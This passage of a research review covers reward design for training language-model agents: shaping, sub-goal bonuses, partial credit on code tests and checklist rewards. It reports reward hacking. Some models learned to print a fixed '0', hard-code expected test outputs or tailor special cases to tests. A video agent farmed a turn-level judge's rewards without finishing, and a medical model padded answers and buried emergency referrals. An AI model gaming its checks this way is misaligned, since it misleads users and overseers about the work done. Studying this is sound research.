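and adding it to the task's own reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

Suppose the bicycle can be in three places, A, B and C, with potentials of 0, 0.5 and 1 because C is nearest the goal. The table shows one lap from A through B and C and back to A. The last column gives each bonus's discounted value at the start of the lap.

| Move | Reward for approaching, no penalty for retreating | Shaping, γ = 1 | Shaping, γ = 0.9, discounted |
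|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| B to C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| C to A | 0 | −1 | −0.81 |
| Whole lap | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first scheme gives the agent a reward of 1 for every lap, so it collects more by circling forever than by reaching its destination. Under shaping, the agent loses exactly as much reward riding back to A as it gained riding out, so a lap adds no net reward.

The same cancellation happens on any path. Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the bonuses over an attempt of T steps add up to γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start). If every end state has a potential of 0, all attempts from the same start collect the same amount, −Φ(start), and the bonuses can't change which attempt is best. The potential must also be 0 at the end of failed attempts, including those that run out of time. Otherwise, the bonuses reward the agent for stopping in a state with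 high potential.

Potential-based shaping has no effect on a language model trained with GRPO if the trainer adds the bonuses into one score per rollout. Every rollout in a group receives the same total bonus, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's mean. Shaping can help only if the algorithm uses the bonuses step by step. Even then, it lowers the return from a state by the potential Φ(s) whatever the agent does next, so in a policy-gradient method it works like a baseline. It can make the updates less noisy, but it doesn't make reaching a sub-goal valuable in itself.

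### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem applies to the optimal policy, which may differ greatly from the policy the agent has learned when training stops. How fast the agent learns depends on the potential Φ. The ideal Φ is the value of each state under the optimal policy, but nobody knows these values before training.

Okudo and Yamada's experiments show how much a poor potential can hurt learning. In one, an agent had to find the shortest route through four connected rooms, and ten people each suggested two sub-goals on the way. One method used a fixed potential of 1 at each sub-goal and 0 everywhere else. With γ = 0.99, this adds 0.99 to the reward when the agent arrives at a sub-goal and subtracts 1 on the next step, so the agent gets no lasting sign of progress. The other, Okudo and Yamada's own, used a potential that depended on how many sub-goals the agent had passed, and it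 estimated the value of each stage during training.

| Shaping | Episodes until the four-room route took 50 steps | Final success rate of a robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 0.63 |
| Fixed potential at human sub-goals | 59.6 | 0.49 |
| Learned potential, human sub-goals | 33.0 | 0.67 |
| Learned potential, random sub-goals | 36.3 | 0.43 |

The fixed potential slowed learning in the four rooms even though people had chosen sensible sub-goals. Random sub-goals did nearly as well as human ones there, probably because about 65% of them lay on an optimal route. The robot arm had to grasp a box and move it to a target, and it did clearly worse with random sub-goals than with no shaping at all. The robot results are averages over only five runs, but they still show that the theorem guarantees little in practice, since all four versions have the same optimal policy and random sub-goals still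 hurt performance.

### Rewarding correct answers to sub-questions

The recent methods for language agents described below don't use the potential formula, so its guarantee doesn't cover them. They rely on other protections against farming.

Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *GlobalRAG*, train models to answer questions that take several searches. To find the birth year of a film's director, for example, a model first has to find out who directed the film. The model writes a plan of sub-questions, searches for each answer and then gives a final answer. A teacher model prepares a reference plan with reference answers in advance. The sub-goal reward is

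(sum of the matched sub-answers' scores) / (number of sub-questions in the reference plan)

where each score measures the overlap in words with the reference answer. If the reference plan has three sub-questions and the model answers two correctly, it earns 0.67. Extra sub-questions earn nothing, since the plan fixes the number of places to score, and searching earns nothing unless the answer is right.

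The full reward adds three more process terms, for the output format, the structure of the plan and the wording of its sub-questions. A weight w multiplies all four process terms, and the final answer counts separately:

R = w × (process terms) + (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0)

w = 1 / (1 + exp((t − 0.9T)/10))

Here t is the current training step and T is the total number of steps. In a 200-step run, w would be 0.98 at step 140, 0.5 at step 180 and 0.12 at the end, so the process terms keep almost their full weight for most of training.

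The next table shows what happened when Luo and colleagues removed one component at a time from a 3-billion-parameter model. The averages over the five question sets are calculated from the published scores.

| Version | Final answers exactly right (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 27.3 |
| Without the reward for plan structure | 26.0 |
| Without fading the process terms | 25.3 |
| Without the reward for sub-question wording | 25.2 |
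| Without the reward for sub-goal answers | 23.2 |

The sub-goal answers mattered most. Luo and colleagues also used the same data to train Search-R1, an earlier method that rewards the outcome and has none of these process terms, and it averaged 23.5%. The version with the planning rewards but without the sub-goal answers did no better. Rewarding a plan that looks right seems to help little unless something also checks that the model carried it out. However, the scores have no error ranges, and one of the five sets has only 125 questions. The method is also biased, because a model that finds a different valid route to the answer loses part of the process reward.

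### Penalising only clear errors

GlobalRAG needs a reference plan for every training question. Diao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HIPIF*, let the agent set its own sub-goals as it goes, and condense the record of each completed one to keep the history short. A positive bonus would be risky here, because an agent that sets its own sub-goals could choose trivial ones. HIPIF therefore pays nothing for completing a sub-goal. It gives 10 for finishing the task, and subtracts 0.1 at a step in these cases:

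- The sub-goal names no object or place that exists in the environment.
- The sub-goal ended in an error message, even though the attempt as a whole succeeded.
- The agent has repeated an action and received the same response for the third time within one sub-goal.
- The output lacks the required format.

With a reward of 10 for success, the effect of a 0.1 penalty depends on the other scores in the group. Each step's score is the final reward plus any penalties at that step, and the algorithm calculates the step's advantage by dividing the score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If half the steps in a group come from successful attempts, the standard deviation is about 5, and a penalty shifts a step's advantage by only 0.02. If every attempt failed and a tenth of the steps incurred one penalty each, the standard deviation is 0.03 and a penalised step gets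 an advantage of −3. The penalties therefore have the most effect in groups where every attempt gets the same final reward.

With a 3-billion-parameter model, removing the process penalties lowered success from 96.1% to 90.3% in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. That is a difference of about eight of the 134 test tasks. Success also fell from 63.3% to 57.9% in VirtualHome, another household simulation, and from 64.8% to 57.0% in ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments. A 7-billion-parameter model also did worse without the penalties in all three. Removing the whole sub-goal structure, including the condensed history, lowered the smaller model's ALFWorld success much further, to 73.9%. Most of HIPIF's advantage over ordinary GRPO therefore comes from how the agent organises its work.

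Performance depended on the size of the penalty. A penalty of 0.2 helped early in training but made later performance fluctuate, and 0.05 did slightly worse than 0.1. Diao and colleagues chose penalties partly to reduce the risk of reward hacking, but their main experiments don't compare penalties with positive bonuses. The results show that the penalties help, but not whether an agent given bonuses would have farmed them.

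### Partial credit for a program that nearly runs

In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) train a 3-billion-parameter model to enter data-science competitions. The model writes a program that has to import libraries, load the data, build a second model, train it and make predictions. If the program produces a valid entry, the reward is its competition score, usually between −1 and 1. If only that score counted, a program that saved its predictions in the wrong folder would earn no more than one that couldn't load the data.

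The partial-credit scheme starts from −10 for complete failure and adds 0.1 for each stage the program reaches. A program that gets through all five stages but produces no valid entry earns about −9.5, far below the −1 or so that a poor valid entry earns. The agent can't make up for a missing entry by passing more stages, so this sum behaves much like a gate. A frozen copy of the original model inserts print statements into the program, and a script searches the output for the printed text to detect which stages the program reached. Yang and colleagues use a separate copy because the agent could otherwise learn to print "loaded data" without loading anything.

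On the three tasks shown in the paper, average scores rose faster and levelled off sooner with partial credit. On an image task, one of the runs without partial credit never produced a valid entry. The paper's main result, an average improvement of 22% over prompting the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 12 tasks, reflects the whole method, so it is weak evidence about partial credit alone. The untrained model could also already produce a valid entry for each of the 12 tasks at least once in 128 attempts, so none of them tests whether partial credit can help an agent that never finishes.

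### When the process reward rises and the result falls

A program can check whether data has loaded, but many intermediate steps need a judgment of quality. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) studies agents that edit film trailers. The four types of task are selecting shots, putting them in order, making a rough cut, and making a fine cut with sound and transitions. The untrained model, Qwen3.5-9B, averaged 15 to 22 turns for each of the first three types and 87 for a fine cut.

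A language model acting as a judge scored every turn, and the training algorithm combined the two signals as

advantage = outcome advantage + λ × process advantage

The process advantage compares a turn's score with the scores other attempts received at the same turn number. The outcome score came from a fixed formula, a different judge model or both, depending on the task type. One agent trained on the outcome alone, a second kept λ at 0.5 throughout, and a third used 0.5 until update 20 and then reduced it to zero by update 30. Training lasted 50 updates. Each trained agent then made four attempts at each of 81 tasks from six unseen films.

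| Training | Selecting shots | Rough cut | Fine cut | All tasks | Attempts cut off by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| Fixed process weight | 0.482 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Process weight faded out | 0.804 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent made 166 tool calls per attempt, against 52 for the agent trained on the outcome alone, and often ran out of budget before it submitted a result, an example of sub-goal neglect. It ended up worse than the untrained model at selecting shots. Inspecting more footage is sensible at almost any single turn, so a judge that scores one turn at a time can give every inspection a good score even if the agent never submits a result.

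Fading out the process reward reversed most of this harm and preserved some of the useful behavior. The third agent still looked at 130 images per attempt, compared with 84 for the agent trained on the outcome alone, and scored 45% higher on fine cuts. It gained at most 10% on the other three types, and did slightly worse at selecting shots and making rough cuts.

Zhao and colleagues offer a possible reason why the fine cut benefited most. Outcome-only GRPO gives every turn of an attempt the same advantage, which works badly if good and bad turns are mixed. They measured this mixing on a scale from 0 (the non-neutral turns are all good or all bad) to 1 (an even split). Fine cuts scored 0.65, and the other types scored between 0.30 and 0.39. The judge that supplied the process rewards also labelled these turns, so the measurement isn't independent of the method.

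The four attempts per task repeat only the test, so they don't show how much the result would vary between training runs. The decision to start fading at update 20 also came from watching the fixed-weight run go wrong, so a designer with a new task wouldn't know in advance when to start. GlobalRAG also benefited from fading, but its process weight didn't fall to half until 90% of training was over.

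### An easier sub-goal as a distraction

Bonuses act on whatever the agent already tends to do, and some models tend to start with the wrong part of the task. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this tendency in ALFWorld with three general language models and three *decision models*, which choose among given options and assign each a probability. It used 116 situations where the agent stood at the destination holding an object that it still had to clean, heat or cool. For example, an agent told to put a heated mug on the table was at the table with a cold mug.

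JEV, one of the decision models, gave 63.8% of its probability to putting the mug down and 14.6% to actions towards the step that had to come first. Removing the placement from the instruction, so that the task was only to heat the mug, lowered the first figure to 2.5% and raised the second to 77.6%. All six models shifted in the same direction. They could identify the required step, but an easier sub-goal in the instruction drew them away from it. A general reminder to consider dependencies barely helped, changing success by between −2.8 and +5.2 percentage points.

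The test used frozen models and no reward, so it shows that the distraction exists but not that a reward rule caused it. It does suggest how a bonus could make the distraction worse. An agent already inclined to put down the cold mug would collect a placement bonus often and a heating bonus rarely, so training would strengthen that habit.

A step-by-step judge can make the same mistake. In one recorded attempt, JEV rated how much each action had helped. Given only the history up to each action, it scored putting the cold mug in a cabinet at 0.79 and opening the microwave at 0.20. With the whole attempt available, the scores were 0.60 and 0.76.

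Liu and colleagues used such ratings to train a 1.5-billion-parameter agent, adding them to the outcome advantage with a fixed weight of 0.5.

| Question to the judge | What the judge saw | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|---|
| Did this action help? | Whole attempt | 82.9% |
| Did this action help? | History only | 78.3% |
| Will the task succeed? | History only | 79.0% |
| Will the task succeed? | Whole attempt | 69.3% |

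The last combination fails because a judge that has seen how the attempt ended gives every action almost the same rating, which does little to identify the actions that helped. The best combination had its largest lead on tasks where one step must come first, with 86.8% success, 6.9 to 16.2 points above the other three. Outcome-only training reached 72.8%, but that figure comes from another paper, so the comparison among the four combinations is more reliable.

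The video agent failed with the same fixed weight of 0.5. Its judge was given only the history and the tool's response, and its attempts could run well past the 30 actions the ALFWorld agent was allowed. Its trainer also divided the process scores by their standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. Any of these could explain why the ALFWorld agent improved and the video agent stopped finishing its tasks, but no experiment has tested them separately.

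### When sub-goal bonuses help

Bonuses help most when the agent reaches some sub-goals but rarely finishes the task. If it often finishes, the outcome alone gives it enough information, as in the shorter editing tasks. An agent that never reaches the first sub-goal won't receive the bonus, so it needs easier tasks or demonstrations first.

The reward for completing the whole task must also be large enough relative to the sub-goal bonuses. Take the earlier agent with 4 units of effort and constant returns, which spent 2 units each on the fix and the test and nothing on documentation. Suppose each part now earns a bonus b, and completing all three earns a further reward C. For each unit of effort, moving a little from the fix to the documentation loses b/2 in fix bonuses and gains b/6 in documentation bonuses, a net loss of b/3. It also raises the expected completion reward by C/6. The move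 therefore increases the expected total reward only if C is more than twice b. Below that, the fully trained agent never completes the task. With C at ten times b, its best split completes the task 9.3% of the time, close to the 9.9% it would reach if only completion counted. HIPIF's ratio of 100 to 1 and the large gap below a valid competition entry both leave a wide margin.

A bonus should reward a result that a program can confirm, and the agent should receive it only once. If the agent can undo the result and achieve it again, undoing it should carry a penalty equal to the bonus. If the sub-goals have an order, the program has to check that too. For example, if the agent must heat a mug before putting it on the table, putting it there should earn a bonus only if the mug is hot. If only a language model can judge the steps, it should probably score them after the attempt has ended.

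Fading out the bonuses is a sensible precaution when the judge may be wrong, provided the agent by then finishes often enough to learn from the outcome alone. The designer should track the completion rate separately from the total reward during training, because in the video-editing run the process reward rose while the agent was losing the ability to finish.

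## Should a program that passes only some tests earn partial credit?

A program that prints the right answer on 19 of 20 tests is still wrong, and contest organisers differ on whether to give it any points. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes both approaches. The International Olympiad in Informatics divides each problem into subtasks with different input limits and gives credit for each subtask whose tests a program passes. The International Collegiate Programming Contest gives no credit until a program passes every hidden test.

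Trainers of coding models face the same choice. If a problem has K tests and a program passes k of them, the two standard rewards are

binary reward = 1 if k = K, otherwise 0

pass-rate reward = k / K

The binary reward is all-or-nothing, and the pass rate is an equally weighted average of the test results. Code allows an unusually clean comparison between them because a computer checks each test exactly and the user wants every test to pass (k = K). A trainer can therefore judge both rewards by how often the trained model writes a program that passes all the tests.

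The main argument for the pass rate is that it can still rank the programs in a group when all of them fail, whereas the binary reward produces no update. A faulty test also distorts the pass rate less than the binary reward, just as a judge's false alarm distorts an average of step scores less than their minimum. If one of 20 tests expects the wrong output, a correct program earns 0.95 under the pass rate but 0 under the binary reward. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that graded rewards did better than sparse ones with several sets of training tests, including one whose invalid tests had not been removed.

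The argument for a binary reward is that it gives credit only for what the user wants, a program that passes every test. A program can pass most of its tests with a method that could never pass them all, and a score based on the pass rate would still reward that program.

### The same training with two rewards

In a study from May 2026, Li and colleagues compared the two rewards, keeping the rest of the training the same. They used two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B, and one non-reasoning model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They took 3,521 training problems and 403 test problems from two public collections of Python problems, LeetCodeDataset and LiveCodeBench. Each run lasted 768 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 rollouts per problem. They trained all three models with GRPO. They also trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with RLOO (reinforce leave-one-out), which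 subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

The table gives pass@1, the chance that one program passes all its tests, and pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 programs does, both as percentages.

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
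| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

On pass@1, the only difference above 0.3 points is on Qwen3-4B, where the binary reward did better. The binary reward also has the higher pass@16 in every row, but this is weak evidence that it is better. In the first row, the binary-trained model solved 15 test problems that the pass-rate-trained model didn't, and the reverse happened on 8. If the rewards were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five. The four rows also share the same test problems, so they aren't independent confirmations. The study is better evidence that the pass rate brought no reliable gain than that it did harm.

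Rewarding the pass rate also did not enable the model to solve a new set of hard problems. In the same comparison, the two models either both solved or both failed 97% of the training problems. Of the remaining 97 problems, one model solved 52 and the other solved 45.

Under GRPO, the model trained on the pass rate was clearly ahead at first, but the lead disappeared as training went on. The early lead was much smaller under RLOO, and Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation explains the difference. Suppose 15 of 16 programs pass nothing and one passes a tenth of its tests. GRPO gives that program an advantage of 3.87, the same as it would get for passing every test. RLOO gives it 0.1, compared with 1 for passing every test. GRPO therefore learns quickly from small partial successes, whether or not they lead to programs that pass every test.

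Li and colleagues also tried two refinements on the first model with GRPO. The first gave harder tests more weight, an idea from *MiMo* (2025), a report on Xiaomi's reasoning model. *MiMo* sorts tests into difficulty groups according to how often models pass them. Its soft scheme divides each group's points equally among the group's tests. Its strict scheme awards a group's points only if the program passes every test in that group and in all easier groups. Li and colleagues approximated the idea with a weighted average because Xiaomi hasn't published key details. This version reached 40.4% on pass@1 and 55.3% on pass@16. The second refinement used the pass rate as the reward for the first 256 updates and the binary reward for the remaining 512, and reached 40.6% and 57.8%. Neither meaningfully improved on the binary reward alone, which reached 40.6% and 57.6%.

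*Magistral* (2025), from the French company Mistral, lists a similar result among its unsuccessful approaches. When Mistral rewarded programs in proportion to the share of tests they passed, it had to discard only a third as much data for having identical rewards, but after 250 steps the model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench.

### Why more feedback didn't help

Li and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation, that tests on the same problem pass or fail together and so make the pass rate nearly binary. Among groups whose rewards weren't all identical, 77.5% contained at least three different pass rates, and 47.2% of the programs had a pass rate strictly between 0 and 1.

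The researchers then tested whether the updates made correct programs more likely. They took a model from early in a pass-rate run and chose 392 problems for which none of its 16 programs was fully correct but a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, could supply a correct one. For each problem, they applied one small GRPO update based on the model's own 16 programs and measured the change in the correct program's probability. On average, it hardly changed. When they added a rewritten version of the correct program to the group with a reward of 1, the correct program's probability rose noticeably.

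The second result is unsurprising because the added program was a paraphrase of the one being measured. The first is more informative, but it does not rule out that the model moved towards a different correct program. A problem usually has many, and some could look nothing like DeepSeek-R1's. The probe also measures a single update, whereas training involves hundreds.

The total was so small because the effects of individual programs largely cancelled. Within a group, reinforcing some programs made the correct solution more likely, while reinforcing others made it less likely. In one example, the task was to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12345. One program, which relied on dividing very large integers, passed 84% of the tests before running out of time and received a high advantage. Another was closer to a working method but had a logical error,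 so it passed fewer tests and training made it less likely.

To see how common this was, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the correct one. They counted a program as helpful if it was close to the correct solution and needed only a small repair, and as harmful if it used the wrong algorithm, ran too slowly to finish in time, or contained special cases tailored to the tests. Both kinds appeared for 318 of the 392 problems. In 116 of those 318 (36.5%), the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one. In 225 of the 392 (57.4%), GRPO gave at least one harmful program a positive advantage and at least one helpful program a negative one.

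The first figure stayed between 28.8% and 37.4% when Li and colleagues changed the judge's instructions and tried a second judge. The second varied from 21.5% to 57.5%, so it depends heavily on how strictly the judge sorts the programs. Even at a reversal rate of 36.5%, the most successful harmful program did not outscore the most successful helpful one in nearly two thirds of cases. The pass rate is therefore a poor but not worthless guide to how close a program is to being correct, which leaves room for a better-designed form of partial credit.

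### Paying for programs that merely run

Partial credit can also reward a program merely for running. Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, trained Qwen3-4B to write programs in languages rare in its training data, such as Lua and Fortran. They normally used a binary reward, but in two Lua runs they also gave 0.2 to programs that ran without an error and produced the wrong output. The models often learned to announce a "draft" answer and submit a program that ignored the problem, for example by printing a fixed "0".

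Printing "0" reliably earns 0.2. Suppose a serious attempt has a 5% chance of passing every test, a 40% chance of crashing, and a 55% chance of running but failing at least one test. It then earns 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.16 on average, which is less than printing "0" earns. In general, printing "0" earns more whenever a serious attempt is over four times as likely to crash as to pass every test, which is plausible in a programming language the model writes poorly. Under a pass-rate reward, printing "0" would earn only the fraction of tests whose answer is 0.

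| Reward | LiveCodeBench problems in Lua (%) | Held-out Codeforces problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 23.0 | 24.8 |
| With 0.2 for running, first run | 18.6 | 13.3 |
| With 0.2 for running, second run | 20.2 | 15.6 |

The damage is clearest in the right-hand column, although it covers only 105 problems. Two further runs with the binary reward scored 19.9% and 21.6% on LiveCodeBench, so the second partial-credit run is within normal variation. Both partial-credit runs finished well above the untrained model's 11%, so the models had still learned some Lua. When Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also rewarded programs that passed only the tests shown in the prompt, the models tended to copy the expected outputs of those tests into their programs.

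*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) gives even more credit for running. A program scores 0.2 for valid syntax, rising to 0.4 if it runs without an error and 0.6 if it prints anything. The share of tests it passes determines the remaining 0.4. The credit for printing addresses a real problem, since about a quarter of failures in the paper's trials of existing models printed no output, often because the program calculated a value and never printed it. But this scheme leaves little extra reward for solving the task. The full reward gives this score a weight of 0.6 and a security check 0.4, so a harmless program that prints "0" and passes no tests earns 0.76 out of 1. By contrast, the stage credit that Yang and colleagues gave to data-science programs stayed far below the score of any valid entry.

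Sijwali and Saha trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with PPO and tested it on 20 problems. Their best version wrote valid syntax for 12 problems, up from 9 before reinforcement learning, and passed at least one test on a single problem. Two other PPO versions did worse than the starting model, with valid syntax on 3 and 5 problems. They call the study a pilot and include no run with a binary reward for comparison, so it can't show whether partial credit helped.

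### When easy tests outnumber hard ones

The pass rate counts every test equally, and most tests are easy. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, measured this for Qwen3-8B on TACO, a large set of contest problems. For 53% of the problems, more than nine in ten tests were ones that the model's programs passed over 80% of the time. These easy tests contribute most of a group's average reward, so a program beats that average mainly by passing more of them. Wang and colleagues call this *cardinality bias*.

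Suppose a problem has 90 easy tests and 10 hard ones. One program passes all the easy tests and none of the hard ones. Another passes all the hard tests, but a small bug makes it fail 15 easy ones. If the reward is the pass rate, the first program earns 0.90 and the second 0.85, so training favours the program that can't handle the hard cases.

Wang and colleagues' method, VeRPO, instead gives each test the weight

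exp(−α × ρ) / (number of tests with a similar ρ)

where ρ is the share of the current group's programs that pass the test and α sets how strongly to favour rarely passed tests. The count in the denominator is a smooth one, so tests with nearly equal values of ρ count almost fully. In the example, if the easy tests all have one value of ρ and the hard tests another, the division alone gives the first program 90/90 + 0/10 = 1 and the second 75/90 + 10/10 = 1.83. The exponential increases the second program's lead. VeRPO recalculates the weights for each group, so a test loses weight as the model masters it.

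VeRPO also keeps an all-or-nothing reward for passing every test. It calculates an advantage from each reward and adds the two. The next table shows pass@1 on Codeforces contest problems when the model had up to four attempts per problem and received the test results after each one.

| Form of partial credit | Alone (%) | With the all-or-nothing reward (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.7 |
| Plain pass rate | 29.4 | 35.8 |
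| More weight on hard tests | 35.2 | 35.1 |
| Full VeRPO weights | 37.6 | 40.4 |

Wang and colleagues report an 8.8-point gain over ordinary GRPO with a binary reward, which scored 31.6%. About 3 of those points don't come from partial credit, because VeRPO scored 34.7% without it. One possible reason is that VeRPO's all-or-nothing reward is larger when the model needs fewer attempts. Compared with the 34.7% baseline, partial credit based on the plain pass rate added about 1 point, and the full weights added nearly 6.

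These results fit those of Li and colleagues better than the headline gain suggests. The plain pass rate alone did worse than a binary reward in this study too. VeRPO's gain was also much smaller when the model had only one attempt, as in Li and colleagues' study. That gain averaged 1.3 points across the benchmarks, and because the scores have no error ranges, a gain that small could be chance.

The two studies also weighted tests differently. Li and colleagues fixed each test's difficulty in advance and divided each problem's tests into thirds by difficulty rank. If 90% of a problem's tests are easy, most of its "hard" third is easy too, so most of the extra weight goes to easy tests. VeRPO avoids this by correcting for the number of similar tests. In the VeRPO experiments, weighting by difficulty without that correction did no better than the plain pass rate once the all-or-nothing reward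 was included.

### Counting tests with a critic

In the studies so far, except for *SecureCodeRL*, a program's advantage depended on other attempts at the same problem. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, used PPO with a *critic*, a second network that predicts the reward from the work so far. Their agent, a 122-billion-parameter model, carries out tasks in a Linux terminal that can take hundreds of commands. Its reward is

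R = number of tests passed / 20

whatever the total number of tests. An agent that passes 10 of 20 tests earns 0.5, while one that passes 2 of 4 earns 0.1. For attempts at the same task, this ranks them exactly as the pass rate would. The difference is that tasks with more tests count for more, and Yang, Shi and colleagues designed their harder tasks to have more tests. GRPO would remove much of this difference by dividing by each group's standard deviation, but the critic preserves it. The reward also has an odd consequence. The median task has four tests, so solving it completely earns only 0.2, less than half of what the agent earns for getting halfway through a task with 20.

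The trained agent solved 64.0% of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 49.4% before reinforcement learning. In an earlier run with a binary reward, the score rose only from 43.8% to 47.2%, but that run also used different training tasks, a weaker starting model and an untrained critic. Yang, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't isolated the effect of the reward.

They also tried GRPO with the same test-count reward. It solved 46 of the 89 tasks after both 10 and 20 steps, while PPO had solved 50 after 10 steps. They regard a spread of about three tasks as normal variation between evaluations, so a lead of four is weak evidence that PPO is better. PPO's larger gains came after step 60, and they report no GRPO score from that late in training. In this setting, GRPO also needs several long attempts at each task to get a baseline, while PPO can use those attempts on different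 tasks.

The reward also gave agents a reason to keep working just to pass a few more tests. In trials with a 27-billion-parameter model, attempts grew longer. In the main run, the average number of tool calls doubled to about 21 and then levelled off.

### Which differences could explain the results

| Study | Credit for partial success | Extra reward for passing everything | Learned critic | Compared with binary |
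|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Share of tests passed | None | No | No reliable gain |
| *Agnostics* | 0.2 for running | 0.8 | No | Worse |
| *Beyond Binary* | Weighted tests | Separate reward | No | Better |
| *SecureCodeRL* | Stages, then share of tests | None | Yes | Not tested |
| *T1* | Number of tests passed | None | Yes | No matched test |

Neither system with a critic has been fairly compared with a binary reward, so we don't yet know whether a critic makes partial credit work. A critic also may not be enough, because it predicts the reward it is trained on, and a slow program that passes 84% of its tests would still earn more reward than predicted.

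What the tests measure probably matters more. In a contest problem, all the tests check one algorithm on different inputs, so a wrong algorithm can pass many of them without being a step toward a correct one. The terminal tasks in *T1* have tests for separate requirements, each meant to represent a similar amount of work. An agent that passes three of four such tests has probably done much of the job. This could explain why test counts seemed to work as a reward there, although no study has varied the kind of test while keeping the rest of the training fixed.

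The difficulty of the tasks relative to the model also matters. By the end of training, Li and colleagues' first model could solve about three quarters of its training problems at least once in a group of samples, so the binary reward had plenty of successes to reinforce. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) studies families of artificial problems that the starting model never solves, even in many attempts. The paper explores several ways to get learning started, including a warm-up with graded rewards. After a long period of near-zero reward, its models abruptly climbed to near-perfect accuracy. Training with this warm-up resembles the two-stage training that brought Li and colleagues no gain, but on these problems a binary reward has no successes to reinforce at first.

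A weak starting model is in the same position on ordinary problems, which is the best argument for staged credit like that of Sijwali and Saha. But such a model is also the most likely to learn to collect a safe 0.2 instead of seriously attempting the problem. Staged credit, like bonuses for sub-goals, should therefore be very small and stop once the model passes tests regularly.

Rewarding complete success separately seems safer than using the pass rate alone. In *Beyond Binary*, adding the all-or-nothing reward to the plain pass rate raised the score on all five benchmarks in that comparison. *RefineRL* (2026) expresses a similar preference in a single formula, squaring the share of tests a program passes before its first failure. The first half of the tests is therefore worth 0.25 and the second half 0.75.

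For changes to existing software, the trainer also has to decide which tests should count toward the reward. Suppose a project has 100 tests of what it already does and 12 of the feature the user requested. An agent that changes nothing passes 100 of the 112, so a reward equal to the overall pass rate would give it 0.89. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) avoids this by using the old tests only as a gate. If the agent breaks any of them, it earns nothing. Otherwise it earns the share of new tests it passes, so doing nothing earns 0 and passing 3 of the 12 earns 0.25.

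## Do checklist rewards teach models to skip the item that matters?

Unit tests can't check whether a reply to a worried parent is good medical advice, so trainers have a judge grade the reply against a rubric and usually add up the scores for each item. A model that misses an emergency can then make up the lost points on easier items. Several experiments have measured how this affects the model's answers.

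### One verdict per criterion or one for the whole answer

Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum *explicit aggregation* and the judge's single rating of the whole answer *implicit aggregation*. In implicit aggregation, the judge sees a label for each item's importance instead of a numerical weight.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. They describe fixed weights as brittle and hard to tune but easier to interpret, and leave practitioners to choose between the two methods. A single list of generic criteria, such as whether the response is concise, did worse than checklists written for each question.

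Another experiment varied what the judge could consult. It used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Each of the four models in the table learned from one overall rating per answer and was tested on 1,000 conversations kept out of training.

| What the judge consulted during training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the question and answer | 23.9 |
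| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A checklist written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A checklist written from a reference answer | 35.9 |

A checklist clearly helps the judge, but this experiment doesn't test the weighted sum. The main comparison includes it, but GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the finished models, so a habit that it scored too highly would have raised both the rewards and the final grades.

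### Higher coverage, worse advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests how a weighted-sum reward affects medical advice. The study trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for 300 GRPO steps on checklists of about 30 criteria each, with three random seeds. It then scored the model on HealthBench in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on the criteria written for each conversation, the same kind of checklist used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

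Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In repeat runs, scored on 300 conversations, most of the drop came in the first 50 steps, when appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9. It ended at 23.8. With the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

After training, the model wrote about four times as much. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Under one of them, the emergency referral must not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

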